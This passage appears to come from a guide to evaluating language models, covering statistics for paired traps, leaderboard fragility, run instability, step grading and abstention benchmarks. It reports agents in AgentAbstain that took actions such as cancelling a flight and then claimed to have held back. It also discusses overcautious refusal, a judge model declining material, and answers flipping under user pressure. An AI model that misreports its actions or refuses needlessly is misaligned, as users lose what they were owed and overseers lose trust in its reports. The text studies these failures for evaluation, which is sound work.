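| A avoids the trap | 155 | 5 |
| A repeats the control's answer | 25 | 15 |

A's trap rate is 20% and B's is 10%. The 170 pairs on which they had the same result don't help distinguish them. On the other 30, A fell for the trap in 25 and B in five. If the systems were equally prone to the trap, a split this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tests. With this much overlap between the systems' failures, about 115 pairs would be enough, instead of 200 for each system. If the systems solved different controls, the tester should compare them only on the pairs whose controls both solved, and report how many pairs this excludes.

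These calculations treat every pair as separate evidence. Ten versions of one contract puzzle should count as much closer to one pair than to ten, because a system that fails one version will probably fail them all. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It cites an analysis by Messing that found typical standard errors in language-model testing to be 40% to 60% too small.

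Comparing several systems increases the chance of finding a false difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models. With a 5% risk of error for each of the six comparisons, at least one false difference appeared 19% of the time. Six real models, all small and old, also answered the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 comparisons seemed to show a difference, but only three still did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

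### Rankings on thin evidence

Leaderboards seldom make such corrections. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average over many tasks, comparing up to 20 of the top models on each. Oh called a comparison fragile if it failed any of these tests:

- The average gap is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks.
- The higher-ranked model wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
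- Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for MMLU to 75% on one for forecasting, and was over half on six of the ten leaderboards. On the MMLU leaderboard, fragile comparisons were most common among the top ten models, where the first two were less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven made little difference, so adding tasks of the same kind may not help.

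A fragile ranking can still be correct, because a model may lose narrowly on most tasks and win by a lot on the few that matter to a particular user. Each comparison also has three chances to fail, which raises the failure totals. Oh's results are better evidence against the claim that the top model is better on every task than against the ranking itself. None of the tests separates atypical cases from typical ones, so even a solid lead could come entirely from typical cases.

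### Brittleness or instability

A system is unstable if its answers change when nothing important has changed. To distinguish this from brittleness, testers can run each control and trap several times, along with a reworded or reformatted control. Here are some invented results for three systems, each given ten runs per version:

| System | Control right | Reworded control right | Trap right |
|---|---|---|---|
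| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 5 |

A looks brittle because it fails only when the decisive cue changes. B is unreliable on every version. C may be failing on the trap just because the text was edited.

Running a test once can make B's kind of failure look like a difference between systems. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analyzing test results, notes that one model can differ from itself between runs by more than the published gap between two models. Repeating the test reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having few cases:

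(standard error)² = (variation between cases + variation between runs / r) / n

Here n is the number of cases and r is the number of runs of each. Suppose a model averages 80% on 50 cases, with a variance of 0.10 between cases and 0.06 between runs. The standard error is 5.7 points with one run of each case and 4.6 with ten. Running 100 cases once would lower it to 4.0 points with a fifth as many runs as the ten-run test. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes an index that includes a physics test with 40 problems, each run five times. The resulting 200 answers cover only 40 problems.

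*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured instability in nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. It used mathematics problems, health questions and harmful requests that a model should refuse, and added "baits" that left the right answer unchanged. In a bait, the user might suggest a wrong answer, mention a false fact, ask "Are you sure?" or bring up something related but unhelpful. For the health questions and harmful requests, the benchmark also simulated earlier conversation with users who differed in first language, education, manner or insurance.

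The degradation rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. The flip rate is the share of all answers that change in either direction, so it also counts changes that cancel out in the average. Unhelpful context did the most damage on the health questions, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. The simulated conversations led to rates above 17% on those questions and up to 12.5% on the harmful requests.

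Some of these answers might have changed by chance. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would have a degradation rate of 20% and a flip rate of 32% if someone asked it every question twice. Averaging over five runs, as Kondrup and colleagues did, makes the rates more precise but doesn't remove the changes due to chance. A tester should measure the same rates between two plain runs and subtract them from the test's rates.

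The samples were also small, with 15 competition mathematics problems, 100 health questions and 100 harmful requests. An AI judge confirmed that the additions preserved the task for nearly all the mathematics and health questions, but for only 35% of the harmful requests. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge refusing to engage with such material. The changes are evidence of instability because no decisive cue was involved, although the researchers call them brittleness.

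A test can also mix the two problems. AA-Symmetry, another test run by Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision holds when someone moves or rewords the options or negates the question. Moving the options should not change the answer, but negating the question should turn a yes into a no. A model that misses the "not" has ignored a decisive cue, so testers should score the two kinds of failure separately.

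### Grading the steps as well as the answer

A system can get a trap right for a bad reason. In the cleaning contract with the late notice, someone could correctly answer December 31, 2027 because they hadn't noticed that the contract renews at all. A grader can catch this by recording four things about each reply:

- whether the final answer is right
- whether the reply mentions the decisive cue
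- whether it draws the right conclusion from the cue
- whether it relies on anything invented

It is best to score the answer and the reasoning separately, so that good reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. Some tests give credit only if a reply meets every requirement. That suits work in which one mistake ruins the result, but it lowers scores for reasons other than brittleness. A system that meets each of five independent requirements 95% of the time would pass only about 77% of the cases.

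Written reasoning can leave out what produced an answer, so graders should also use records of what a system did. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, while the other has one change that means the agent should refuse or ask a question first. In one example, a file is marked in its own data as the 2024 version, but the approved version listed in a registry is from 2025.

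For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, an agent passed only if the log of its actions and its final message both showed the right decision. This exposed agents that acted and then claimed to have held back. For example, an agent might cancel a flight, find no suitable replacement and then report the problem. A grader who read only the last message might mark this as a sensible refusal, although the traveler no longer has a flight.

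The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results can't show which failures were consistent. Scores for each of the eight kinds of problem are also imprecise, because each kind had only 30 to 39 pairs. A score near 60% on one kind has a margin of error of about 17 points.

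An AI model judged the agents' messages, and testers who use such a judge need to check it against people. Suppose the check shows that the judge catches 90% of bad replies but also marks 5% of good ones as bad. If it marks 15% of all replies as bad, the true share is

(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 11.8%

The correction is only as good as the check, and the judge's error rates may be higher on traps than on ordinary cases.

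### Testing whether a system knows a case is unusual

A system that can't solve an atypical case may still avoid harm if it asks a question, passes the case to a person or lowers its confidence. Testers need to measure whether it does any of these unprompted separately from whether it can recognize an atypical case when asked.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered, and no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were also given background passages.

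The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is clear, but most of the models were worse at identifying clear questions, so some of their success at recognition came from calling too many questions ambiguous. A tester should subtract the rate of false alarms, as Li and colleagues did for needless caution. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, which also guards against overcautious models scoring well by including answerable questions in each of its 20 datasets. The unanswerable questions cover six reasons for not answering, including false premises, missing information and facts that have changed since training.

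The scoring has to make deferring worthwhile. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and deferring earns nothing, a system does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1, and 75% when c = 3, which fits a case where a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Testers should state the penalty in the instructions, because a system can't adjust its threshold to a penalty it hasn't been given.

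To test confidence, testers can ask for a probability with each answer and compare the averages for controls and traps. A system that averages 95% on both has not detected anything unusual. Testers can also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, and the same answer with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Lower confidence on the controls as well as the traps would suggest general caution.

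### What guessing rates measure

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models admit to not knowing a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it leaves out the questions a model got right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) report these rates for leading models:

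| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | October 2026 |

A high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. A model that knows 90% of the facts and guesses wrong on half the rest gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions. A model that knows 40% and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest has a much lower rate, but gives wrong answers to 6%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher rate than Argon, but it also answers more questions correctly, 58% compared with 48%.

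The rates only partly indicate how models handle atypical cases. When a model can't recall a fact, it can notice that the answer is missing, but in a trap a plausible answer comes easily and the model has to notice that it doesn't fit. A model could therefore decline every factual question it was unsure about and still fall for most traps. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each guessed half the time on this test but rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible engineering problems. The test also doesn't distinguish guesses from false beliefs, since a model that confidently remembers the wrong date has no reason to decline.

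### A guide to interpretation

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Controls right; traps get the control's answer on nearly every run; the system knows the facts when asked | It is brittle on this kind of case |
| The same, but the system fails the knowledge check | It lacks knowledge, and the test can't show whether it is also brittle |
| Controls right, traps wrong in many different ways | The traps are harder or less clear, with little sign of a default response |
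| Answers vary between runs, or change with harmless rewording | It is unstable, and any brittleness has to show up as an additional drop on the traps |
| Traps right, many controls wrong | It is too cautious or expects a trick |
| Controls and traps both mostly wrong | It is weak in the subject generally, and the trap rate rests on few pairs |
| The reply names the decisive cue but the answer ignores it | It noticed the cue, so check whether the answer format let it report the problem |
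| It recognizes unusual cases when asked but answers them as usual | It can detect the problem but can't be relied on to raise it |
| No failures on a small set of traps | The failure rate on such cases is probably below 3 divided by their number |
| One system scores higher, but the interval for the paired difference includes zero | The test hasn't shown which system is better |
| Controls and traps both right, across many unpublished pairs of several kinds | There is no sign of brittleness on the kinds tested |
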